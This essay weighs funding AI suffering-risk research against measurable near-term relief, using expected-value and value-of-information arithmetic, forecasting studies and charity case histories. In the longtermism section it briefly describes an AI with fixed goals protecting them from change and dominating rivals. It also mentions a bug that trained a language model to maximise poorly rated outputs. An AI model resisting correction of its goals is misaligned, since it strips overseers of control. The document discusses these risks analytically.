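# Dividing resources between AI suffering-risk research and measurable relief of suffering

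## The choice between AI suffering-risk research and present relief

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. S-risk researchers pay particular attention to artificial intelligence (AI) because they think very capable AI systems could cause suffering on that scale or help to prevent it. Near-term relief is work meant to reduce human or animal suffering within years, such as disease prevention, pain treatment or farm welfare reform. The two compete for money from people who want to reduce suffering.

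Donors can find out much more about the results of present relief than about the results of AI suffering-risk research. Staff at a clinic that treats pain can ask patients whether they hurt less, and this feedback is early and accurate enough for them to change the treatment if it isn't working. A researcher who publishes a paper on how future AI systems might come into conflict will probably never learn whether the paper made such conflicts rarer, changed nothing, or gave somebody a harmful idea.

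A hypothetical funder gives $1 million a year to AI s-risk research and is considering moving half of it to near-term relief. The funder wants to reduce suffering, regardless of who suffers or when, and has no loyalty to either field. The funder would move the money out of worry that the research might do harm without anyone noticing.

### What counts as an s-risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to all the future suffering that people now could expect to influence. Ajantaival's *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (2025) compares with the past instead, describing s-risks as risks of vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. This definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require an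 estimate of all future suffering.

On either definition an s-risk is different from a risk of human extinction. The Center's paper gives the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones: humanity survives and mostly thrives, and the event is still an s-risk. Factory farming, on the other hand, does not qualify at its present size. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, points out that the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. He sorts s-risks into three classes by how the suffering comes about:

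- Incidental s-risks are side effects. An advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds in order to study human psychology, and those minds might suffer, although nobody wanted them to.
- Agential s-risks involve someone who wants to cause harm. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology and a secure hold on power would be a case.
- Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might live in misery on a great many planets.

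Baumann worries least about natural suffering risks, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He calls his scenarios informed guesses and thinks that together they may cover only a small part of the possibilities. Several of the scenarios depend on digital minds being able to suffer, which philosophers dispute.

### The case for putting s-risks first

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, rests the case on three premises and records objections to each.

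Longtermism is the view that the value of what people do today depends mostly on how it affects the very long-run future, because future beings matter as much as present ones and there will probably be far more of them. The main objection is that people today may have little reliable influence over that future. Later decisions may undo what they achieve, later generations may be better placed to solve the problem, and there are no reliable feedback loops to show whether an effort is working. Baumann answers that this doesn't make all effort futile, since an altruist could at least save and invest until better opportunities appear. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that some states of the world last for a very long time once entered, and that a person who can make a dangerous one less likely need not predict everything that happens after it. AI could create such a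 state because a system with fixed goals would have strong reasons to protect them from change, so the first system able to defeat its rivals might settle the goals that govern the future. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are dangerous.

The second premise, suffering focus, is that preventing severe suffering takes priority over other aims, such as increasing the number of happy people. Critics hold that happiness can outweigh suffering, or that advancing technology will remove most suffering anyway. Baumann cites the growth of factory farming as evidence against this optimism. The dispute does little to settle the choice for the funder with $1 million, because near-term relief also reduces suffering. It would matter more to someone choosing between s-risk research and preventing extinction.

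Worst-case focus is the claim that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent the worst outcomes. Baumann compares three futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the future resembling today contains 1 unit of suffering and the astronomical one contains 1 million. Eliminating all suffering in the first saves 1 unit. Lowering the probability of the astronomical future by 1 in 100,000, with a future like today's replacing it, saves about 10 units in expectation (the probability-weighted average across possible outcomes).

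The objection to focusing on worst cases is that one can justify almost any conclusion by multiplying a tiny probability by a large enough harm. Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Baumann, one of the better-known writers on s-risks, adds that it is unclear how much of expected future suffering lies in the worst cases rather than in moderate ones. He concludes that s-risk work deserves moderate priority and is valuable "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". On that view, a funder still has to weigh it against relieving present suffering.

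### Whether AI safety work lowers s-risks or raises them

An intervention backfires when it increases the harm it was meant to reduce or causes a greater harm elsewhere. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. This is worse than not knowing how large a benefit will be. A donor can give confidently to a vaccine programme without knowing whether it will save 50 lives or 500, but not to a project that may cause more deaths than it prevents.

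MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, raised this question about AI safety work as a whole, including work that targets s-risks. Safety work lowers the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but some of the futures in which AI does so contain hardly any suffering, because the AI has no interest in minds. If humanity survives, it may spread through space, and some of the bad futures become possible again. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets, where a few tickets are utopias and others carry suffering on an unprecedented scale.

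This reasoning overlooks that human survival could also prevent suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* considers alien civilisations, which might cause s-risks of their own. Humanity could therefore increase or reduce the total amount of suffering.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who declared a conflict of interest, answered MichaelStJules with a dartboard analogy. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. The rest of the board represents AIs whose goals resemble human wishes but are wrong in some respect, and parts of that area are terrible. Missing the board means an AI with random goals, which scores zero because it would create few or no suffering minds. If developers would otherwise miss the board, better aim could be harmful. Byrnes thinks they will hit it whatever safety researchers do, because every developer wants an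 AI that does roughly as told and will try the obvious methods. In that case, better aim moves the dart towards the bullseye. He warned that his argument depends on the type of AI he considers most likely.

MichaelStJules was not persuaded that bringing an AI closer to human values helps even then. Such an AI might take more interest in creating sentient beings, some of whom would suffer, and its values would give hostile AIs something to threaten. A small error in an AI's values can also be worse than a large one. Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, describes an extreme case in which an AI learns human values perfectly but, because of a flipped sign, works to minimise them. DiGiovanni cites a real but harmless sign flip at OpenAI, where a bug trained a language model to produce outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them.

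Tomasik describes the risk from such near misses as a curve. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research (work on making AI pursue what people intend), because nobody has aimed at human values. It rises to a peak as alignment improves, then falls to zero when alignment is perfect. Whether one more project raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak the world is on, and nobody knows which side that is. The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik says he has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than AIs with random goals.

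Byrnes also offered an analogy about two teams facing an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rulebook for an hour while the other throws it away and watches television. Neither gets any feedback before play begins, yet he would bet on the team that studied. The analogy favors his side because an hour with the rulebook can hardly leave a team worse off than its rivals, whereas published research can help people who make very different trade-offs. By the end, he and MichaelStJules disagreed only about how much technical safety research helps on some plausible views without doing harm on others. Byrnes believed that most of it does, while MichaelStJules believed that nearly all of it helps on some views and harms on others.

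Neither had data, and the exchange doesn't settle whether general AI safety work helps or harms. DiGiovanni takes a similar view of alignment. He thinks it is unlikely to be robustly positive for s-risks, meaning beneficial across the range of plausible assumptions, which is a weaker claim than saying it does harm. He is more hopeful about narrower projects, such as preventing conflict between AI systems, because they affect fewer things at once.

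The high stakes that make s-risk research attractive also make its mistakes more harmful. In the invented numbers above, a project that raises the probability of the astronomical future by one in 100,000 adds 10 units, as many as a successful project would save. If a project has a 51% chance of the good result and a 49% chance of the bad one, its expected value falls from 10 units to 0.2.

### The argument for moving the money

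The funder's reasons for shifting resources can be put as four premises and a conclusion. Each needs its own test.

1. AI s-risk research may backfire. The dispute over AI safety work makes this credible in general. The funder still has to examine the particular research on offer, and ask whether the people doing it can lower the risk.
2. Little feedback would reveal a backfire. The funder tests this in the same examination, by looking for anything s-risk researchers can observe short of the catastrophe itself.
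3. Near-term relief has feedback. Here the test is historical: how have relief programmes found their mistakes, and did they correct them? The funder then has to ask which effects of relief nobody measures, since a programme with excellent data on patients may have none on its wider consequences.
4. Work that people can correct deserves more weight than work they cannot. The funder starts with this premise, by working out what feedback is worth when a programme might do harm. It comes up again in weighing a speculative argument with enormous stakes against a well-tested one with smaller stakes.
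5. So resources should move from s-risk research to near-term relief. The premises give a direction and no amount. To get from there to $500,000 the funder needs a method for setting shares, and should check whether relief really does well in the circumstances in which the research does badly.

Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute. Someone convinced by the worst-case arithmetic can accept the first three premises and still keep the whole $1 million where it is, because they think even a heavily discounted chance of preventing an astronomical harm beats a certain but small benefit. Premise 2 is also easy to overread. Without feedback, a harmful project could continue for years without anyone stopping it, but the lack of feedback doesn't make the project more likely to be harmful.

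### Stopping, reducing or changing the research

People who worry that s-risk research could backfire often shift between concluding that the funder should stop paying for it, pay for less of it, or pay for a different kind.

Ending funding for the research would send the full $1 million elsewhere. To justify that, the funder has to believe either that the research is harmful or worthless on balance, or that relief is the better use of every dollar. Uncertainty about whether the research helps or harms does not establish the first. If the research has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equally large harm, its expected value is small but positive.

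To justify reducing the share by the proposed $500,000, the funder only has to judge that the second $500,000 spent on s-risk research achieves less than the first $500,000 spent on relief. The funder can still believe that s-risk research does good on balance. Baumann similarly treats priority as a matter of degree.

The remaining option is to keep the $1 million in the field but spend it on different projects. This makes sense if some projects are much more likely to backfire than others, which Byrnes and MichaelStJules were debating by the end of their exchange. MichaelStJules quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, as saying that whenever he looked into an AI-related intervention, he found it nearly as likely to do net harm as net good, so he ended up almost entirely funding work that creates knowledge or trains people. Byrnes suspected that this applied more to AI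 governance than to technical research.

Ajantaival proposes another kind of work that funders could support, on conditions that worsen both present suffering and s-risks, such as cruelty among the powerful, political polarisation and indifference to animals. Funders could track measurable proxies for progress, which would give them some feedback without leaving the field, but only about the proxies. DiGiovanni notes that wider moral concern for other beings could lead a future civilisation to create many more of them, some with miserable lives. Even if surveys showed that concern rising, funders still would not know whether s-risks had gone up or down.

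## What feedback is worth when a programme might do harm

Early feedback that a programme is doing harm lets a funder stop paying for it or change course. That option has value even before anyone knows whether the funder will use it. Without feedback, the funder decides only once, based on the odds known at the start.

Decision theorists call the worth of feedback the value of information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it whenever the evidence might change what the person does. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the result with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other of white. A coin toss decides which urn a marble comes from, and a gambler may bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Betting without knowing the urn wins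 1 on average. A gambler who learns which urn it is before betting will bet only when it is the black one, which raises the average to 1.5.

The whole gain comes from the losing bets the gambler no longer makes. The gain shrinks when the evidence is less conclusive. If one urn holds eight black marbles and two white, and the other the reverse, knowing the urn raises the average only from 1 to 1.1.

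Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that it can be misleading to think of the value of information as the change in expected value after learning it. In the original game, when a gambler learns that the marble will come from the white urn, their expected value falls from 1 to 0. The information is still worth having because it prevents a certain loss of 1.

### The value of being able to stop

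Suppose a ten-year programme has a 0.6 probability of doing 10 units of good a year and a 0.4 probability of doing 10 units of harm a year. If the funder can't find out which it is doing, the expected value of funding it for all ten years is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20 units.

If the funder gets a perfect signal after the first year, a good programme continues and yields 100 units of benefit, while a harmful one stops after doing 10 units of damage. The expected value is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = +56, so the funder should be willing to give up as much as 36 units of benefit to get the signal.

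Real signals are imperfect. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether the programme is good or bad:

- A good programme continues with probability 0.8 and yields 100. With probability 0.2 the funder wrongly stops it after one year, when it has yielded 10. The average is 82.
- A harmful programme stops with probability 0.8, at a cost of 10. With probability 0.2 it runs for the full ten years and costs 100. The average is −28.

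Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives +38, so a signal that is wrong one time in five provides only half the gain of perfect feedback.

At 60% accuracy the gain disappears, because after a bad signal the programme is as likely to be good as harmful, so stopping and continuing are worth the same. Below 60%, the funder should ignore the signal even if it is more accurate than a coin toss, because the programme is still more likely to be good than harmful after a bad signal. A funder who acted on a 55% accurate signal would end up with +15.5, less than the +20 available without any signal.

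### Four conditions for useful feedback

The calculation takes several things for granted. Feedback protects against harm only if:

1. The signal is correlated with the real goal. A charity may know exactly how many painkillers it has handed out, but that number is useful only if it tells the funder something about pain.
2. The signal arrives before most of the effect has occurred. In the example, each year of delay in a perfect signal costs 4 units. The programme is worth +40 if the signal comes after year five and +24 if it comes after year nine.
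3. The programme is reversible, at least in the sense that stopping it prevents the remaining harm. A clinic can withdraw a treatment. A researcher cannot withdraw an idea from the people who have read it, and the harm may come years after the funding has ended.
4. The decision-maker is willing to act on the signal. If the funder stops a harmful programme only half the time after a perfect signal, its value falls from +56 to +38, the same as with an 80% accurate signal that the funder always obeys.

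People often fail to act on feedback. As a young man, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). We would have to look at the history of relief organisations to know whether they do better.

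The timing of feedback matters most when the harm comes early. Suppose the harmful version of the programme does all 100 units of damage in year one. The expected value without feedback is still +20, and a perfect signal after year one doesn't raise it, because the damage is already done. An 80% accurate signal is now worse than none for a funder who always acts on it. The funder stops a fifth of the good programmes without preventing any harm, which lowers the expected value to about +9.

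Near-term relief can fail in this way too. If a charity gives a contaminated vaccine to a whole district in one week, excellent monitoring will reveal the disaster without preventing it. A pilot would help. If the programme runs at a tenth of its size in the first year, the harm shrinks in proportion, and the pilot reliably shows which kind of programme it is, the expected value is about +51. But this works only where harm grows with the size of the programme, and a dangerous idea might do its harm after reaching only one reader.

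### Why feedback alone does not justify moving the money

If the stakes of the programme without feedback were 1,000 times larger, its expected value would rise from +20 to +20,000. The small programme with perfect feedback would still be worth +56, and only +60 even if the funder knew before starting whether it would help or harm.

In this example, a programme with perfect feedback is worth as much as one without feedback whose stakes are 2.8 times as large. This ratio rises as the odds of good and harm approach even. If the probability of doing good is 0.51, the programme is worth +2 without feedback and about +46 with it, a ratio of 23. At 0.501 the ratio is about 225. Someone who thinks s-risk research has stakes 1,000 times those of relief can therefore still prefer the research, even while accepting that it is almost as likely to do harm as good and that nobody will ever find out which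 it did.

High stakes also make feedback more valuable. A perfect signal after year one would add 36,000 units to the large programme but only 36 to the small one. On these numbers, the funder with $1 million has more reason to fund ways of detecting harm within s-risk research than to leave the field.

The case for moving $500,000 needs one of two further premises. The first is a rule that limits the weight given to large, uncertain numbers, which would need its own defence. The second is that it is undetermined whether the research would do more good than harm, so it has no small positive expected value for the high stakes to multiply.

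### When no single probability is justified

The figure of 0.6 may be more precise than anyone's evidence allows. A funder who has read the dispute about AI safety work might be willing to say only that the probability of doing good lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Philosophers call a belief of this kind an imprecise probability. It gives a range of expected values instead of one:

| Programme | If the probability of good is 0.4 | If it is 0.6 |
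|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −20 | +20 |
| 80% accurate signal after year one | +16 | +38 |
| Perfect signal after year one | +34 | +56 |
| No feedback, stakes 1,000 times as large | −20,000 | +20,000 |

Raising the stakes now widens the range of expected values, but the range still includes zero, so the programme could be good or bad in expectation. With feedback, even from the 80% accurate signal, its expected value is positive at every probability considered.

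If the probability is exactly 0.5, the programme without feedback is worth zero, and one extra unit of guaranteed benefit would be enough to justify it. If the funder can only give a range of probabilities, the extra unit moves its value from between −20 and +20 to between −19 and +21, and the funder still can't tell whether the programme is worth running.

The funder's choice given such a range depends on the decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, the funder chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the small programme with feedback, at +34 compared with −20,000. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option that no alternative beats at every probability in the range. The large programme is better at 0.6 and worse at 0.4, so this rule allows either choice. When the sign of the expected value is undetermined, higher stakes no longer mean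 that s-risk research must win, but the funder is not obliged to move any resources.

Imprecise probabilities also weaken Good's guarantee that free evidence never hurts. Bradley and Steele change the urn game so that the gambler knows only that the two urns, with ten marbles each, hold ten black and ten white marbles in total. Before learning which urn the coin has picked, the gambler can put the probability of black at exactly 0.5, because the proportions of black in the two urns average to one half. After learning that it is the left-hand urn, the gambler has no idea how many of its marbles are black, and the probability widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. A gambler who follows gamma-maximin now refuses a bet that was worth 1 on average, and would have paid to avoid hearing which urn it was. The permissive rule allows the gambler to pay to stay ignorant but never requires it.

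The ten-year programme avoids this problem because the funder knows how accurate the signal is. The problem arises when people can observe something clearly but don't know what it means, as with the growth in moral concern that worries DiGiovanni.

The conclusion depends heavily on the range chosen. If the funder could narrow the range to between 0.51 and 0.6, the large programme would be worth between +2,000 and +20,000, and the case for s-risk research would be as strong as before. So the funder has to ask whether experts can judge such odds well enough to rule out everything below 0.5.

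### How far experts can judge the odds without feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied people whose intuition served them well, such as fire commanders. They reviewed the research together and largely agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". For instance, some nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

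The professions in which experience builds skill fit this pattern fairly well. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein also cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to their consistency in environments with weak cues.

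Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician believed he could tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions were very accurate because he was infecting the patients he examined.

People who get good feedback on one part of their work can also mistake their skill at that part for skill at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts who can judge a firm's commercial prospects but not whether its shares are underpriced. S-risk researchers face a similar danger, since colleagues can tell them whether an argument is valid but not whether publishing it will reduce suffering. However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas s-risk researchers mostly rely on explicit arguments, which others can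 check step by step.

Kahneman and Klein go further and treat long-term political forecasting as practically impossible. They base this on a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most of its forecasts looked no more than five years ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report less bleak results over a longer horizon. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts or secession.

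The researchers used Brier scores, which square the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. As a benchmark, they also scored a forecast that gave every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
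|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects but did not vanish. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

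Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance. They say the result came from "easy questions in a placid period of history".

Their questions about nuclear war are closer to the funder's problem. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists' average score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Until a catastrophe happens, the people who thought it unlikely look like the better forecasters, whether or not they were right about the risk.

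Forecasting the effect of an s-risk project is harder than forecasting whether Pakistan would test a bomb, which observers could check. To score a forecast that a research paper will lower the risk of astronomical suffering, they would have to compare the actual future with one in which nobody wrote the paper. Even ordinary long-range forecasts are often hard to check, as Open Philanthropy notes, because the wording was vague or the necessary data are no longer available.

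Discussion among experts might narrow the range even without outcomes to learn from, but the one large attempt on a related subject was discouraging. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists selected for their forecasting skill, to estimate threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Although the two groups had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, neither changed the other's mind much. They were estimating how likely catastrophes are, not whether a given project makes them more or less likely. A funder who consults both groups has good reason to use a range of probabilities, but still has to look at the particular research to decide whether that range extends below 0.5.

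## How near-term relief has found and corrected its mistakes

Relief organisations and their funders have cut or closed programmes after learning that these worked less well than expected. Even in well-documented cases, the evidence often came after they had spent the money, or did not make clear what had caused the results. Factors other than this evidence also influenced funding decisions.

A good track record can mean any of three things:

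- The organisation delivered what it promised, such as vaccines or loans.
- What it delivered had the intended effect, such as more vaccinated children than there would otherwise have been.
- The programme did more good than the best other use of the money.

A charity can hand out every loan on time and leave nobody better off. Even if the borrowers benefit, another charity might help ten times as many people for the same money. At a minimum, the funder needs evidence that a charity's work has its intended effects.

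### VillageReach

GiveWell, which recommends the charities it finds most cost-effective, gave VillageReach its top rating for 2009, 2010 and much of 2011. Donors gave the charity over $2 million as a result. From 2002 to 2007, VillageReach had run a pilot in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, where its teams delivered vaccines to rural clinics so that clinic staff no longer had to fetch them.

In its original review, GiveWell compared Cabo Delgado with the neighbouring province of Niassa, where VillageReach did not work. It estimated that between 2003 and 2008 the share of children immunised rose from 69% to 95% in Cabo Delgado and from 55% to 70% in Niassa. GiveWell credited VillageReach with the whole gap between the provinces in each year. That came to about 95,600 extra children immunised for $3.9 million, or $41 per child and roughly $545 per death averted. Nearly a quarter of those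 children were counted for 2003 and 2004, although VillageReach did not reach most of Cabo Delgado's districts until November 2004.

VillageReach's evaluation also reported that the share of clinics running out of at least one vaccine fell from almost 80% in 2004 to under 1% in 2006. GiveWell did not ask for the raw data until September 2011. GiveWell (2012) then found that many clinics had no data for some months, and that the share averaged 53% before February 2005. A clinic usually had no data because the delivery team had not visited, so some of those clinics may have had no vaccines either.

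The missing data weakened the case for VillageReach only slightly. GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* called it "something of a minor change", because shortages still seemed to have been rare. GiveWell worried more about what had caused the rise in vaccination. Newer survey data showed a larger increase in Niassa than the older data had, so something other than VillageReach might have raised vaccination rates in both provinces. Foreign donors had begun paying into common funds for health care, and GiveWell could not find out how much of that money went to vaccination. But vaccination rates stayed flat in most other provinces, which strengthened the case for VillageReach.

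Even the end of the pilot didn't settle whether the deliveries had caused the improvement. If they had, vaccination rates should have fallen when the deliveries stopped. In VillageReach's own surveys, 88% of one-year-olds were fully vaccinated in 2008 and 89% in 2010, but a national survey in 2011 suggested a fall in Cabo Delgado. The province had also gained 20 health centres in the meantime, which could have hidden the effect of ending the deliveries.

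By 2013 GiveWell no longer had confidence in its 2009 estimate, and it did not produce a new one. The re-analysis was published three years after the original review, when VillageReach had already lost its top rating for another reason. GiveWell (2013) explains that it moved other charities above VillageReach in late 2011 because it thought the project had limited room for more funding.

Feedback on delivery was faster and more useful. When VillageReach restarted the work in 2010, its teams completed deliveries in only 11 of the first 16 months in Cabo Delgado, partly because government money for staff allowances arrived late. VillageReach began paying the allowances itself, and GiveWell reports that every clinic received its deliveries on time for the next four months. VillageReach also paused its plans for four of the eight provinces.

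Some of the delay was avoidable. GiveWell (2012) admitted that it had no record of asking VillageReach why vaccination had risen so much in Niassa. A donor, Ian Turner, commented that he had asked in late 2009 and had heard that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

### No Lean Season

Many poor households in northern Bangladesh go hungry in the months before the main harvest. No Lean Season offered them small interest-free loans so that one member could travel to find work. In the first trial, in 2008, the offer of a loan or grant raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*. Members of those households also ate at least 550 more calories a day. A 2014 trial was also encouraging, but a 2013 trial apparently failed to increase migration, perhaps because of political violence.

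GiveWell made the programme a top charity in November 2017 and estimated that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Evidence Action, the charity in charge, was already expanding it through a local partner, from 16,268 households in 2016 to 158,155 in 2017. GiveWell staff visited as the 2017 season began and reported a "very positive impression" of the partner's competence in *No Lean Season site visit September 2017* (2017), though they had open questions about monitoring.

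A large trial, described in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018), was running during the same season. The researchers randomly chose which of the partner's branches would offer loans, and which villages within those branches would receive the offers. They compared these villages with villages served by branches that made no offers. The offers raised migration by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from −6 to +8 points, well below the 25 to 40 points in the successful pilots. The researchers found no significant effect on calories, food spending or income.

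GiveWell acted on the result within about a year of recommending No Lean Season. Its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains that GiveWell had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the extra migration in the most successful pilot. GiveWell lowered that figure to 40%, which halved the estimated cost-effectiveness, and removed the programme from its list of top charities. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018 and ran another large trial.

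*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the failure. The partner judged its loan officers by how many migration loans they made, and the easiest customers were people who already planned to migrate. A loan to them counted as a successful delivery but didn't cause anyone to migrate. The evidence is indirect. In 2018, only just over half of the households due to receive an offer remembered one, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember.

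In the 2018 trial, the offers raised migration by about 12 percentage points in the original pilot districts and had no effect in the neighbouring districts. That increase was between 30% and 48% of what the pilots had achieved, so GiveWell's guess of 40% was reasonable for the pilot districts but much too high for the neighbouring ones.

Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019 before it had those results. Its *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the decision to the disappointing 2017 trial and to the end of its relationship with the local partner over an alleged bribe that investigators could not corroborate. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and Evidence Action thought it could do more good elsewhere. It stressed that migration subsidies might still work.

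The programme also carried a risk of serious harm. In January 2019 a truck fell on a shelter where migrant workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five came from households in the programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17, whom the programme's rules excluded. Evidence Action said the accident did not drive the closure, and it found no sign in three trials that the programme had increased underage migration. But trials designed to detect changes in migration and income could easily miss a small increase in deaths.

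No Lean Season had two successful pilots, but its main weakness appeared only after it had grown almost tenfold. A pilot can therefore be a less reliable guide to a large programme than the example in the earlier calculation assumed.

### New Incentives

Corrections can also raise an estimate. In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare its expectations for a grant with what happened, typically two to three years later. One covered New Incentives, a charity that gives families in Nigeria cash when they have their infants vaccinated. GiveWell had estimated that its initial $17 million grant would be about 11 times as cost-effective as the benchmark it uses to compare programmes. After reviewing the results for 2021 to 2023, it judged the programme about twice as cost-effective as it had estimated.

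According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, staff found an error in their impact estimates 12 days after publication. They then checked and corrected both published lookbacks.

Some of the gain came from outside the programme, since a dollar now paid for more cash transfers and staff time. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the researcher Alex Cohen said his main lesson was that estimates made before a grant are "pretty noisy". Errors of this size matter because GiveWell (2026) generally considered grants with an estimated value of at least 8 times the benchmark. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a grant that just qualifies might be worth anywhere from 4 to 16 times the benchmark.

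A lookback is weaker evidence than the trials of No Lean Season, because GiveWell is evaluating its own work and much of the result still depends on its model.

### Cage-free housing for hens

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of campaigns to make food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. Open Philanthropy's *The Humane League corporate cage-free campaigns* describes one of these grants, for $1 million over two years. The funder made the grants because it believed hens were much better off without cages. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, argued that cage-free hens fared worse on mortality, air quality, stress and overcrowding. Open Philanthropy initially dismissed these objections as unconvincing.

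The dispute led Open Philanthropy to re-examine the question in *How Will Hen Welfare Be Impacted by the Transition to Cage-Free Housing* (Cotra, 2017). By then, the campaigns had won pledges that, if kept, would move over 70% of American non-organic egg production out of cages. The review confirmed that cage-free hens have more freedom to walk, stretch and lay eggs in nests. Open Philanthropy still believed its grants had been good for hens on balance, but said it had been a mistake not to review the research thoroughly sooner, and thanked its critics for prompting the review.

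Later evidence has been mixed. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare* (2023) also found that cage-free hens can behave more naturally, but reported a greater risk of damage to their breastbones, beaks, skin and feathers. The death rate in cage-free systems appears to fall over time, according to *New study finds cage-free egg-laying hen mortality declines over time*, a report on a large analysis of commercial farm data.

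This is the only one of the four cases in which critics argued that the programme's main effect was harmful. Whether they were right depends partly on how much natural behaviour matters compared with injuries, which production data cannot settle. If the critics had been right, the correction would have come very late, after campaigners had persuaded much of an industry to start rebuilding its barns.

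The four cases establish different things:

| Case | Did it deliver? | Did it have the intended effect? | Was it better than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillageReach pilot | Yes, and vaccine shortages fell | Possibly, but the cause is uncertain | GiveWell came to prefer other charities |
| No Lean Season in 2017 | Loans went out, probably often to people who would have migrated anyway | No sign of it in the trial | Evidence Action decided it had better options |
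| New Incentives | Yes | Yes, on GiveWell's estimate | About 22 times GiveWell's benchmark, on a model |
| Cage-free campaigns | Companies made the pledges, but had not yet carried them all out | Probably, despite more injuries | The welfare reviews did not address this |

### Where correction fails

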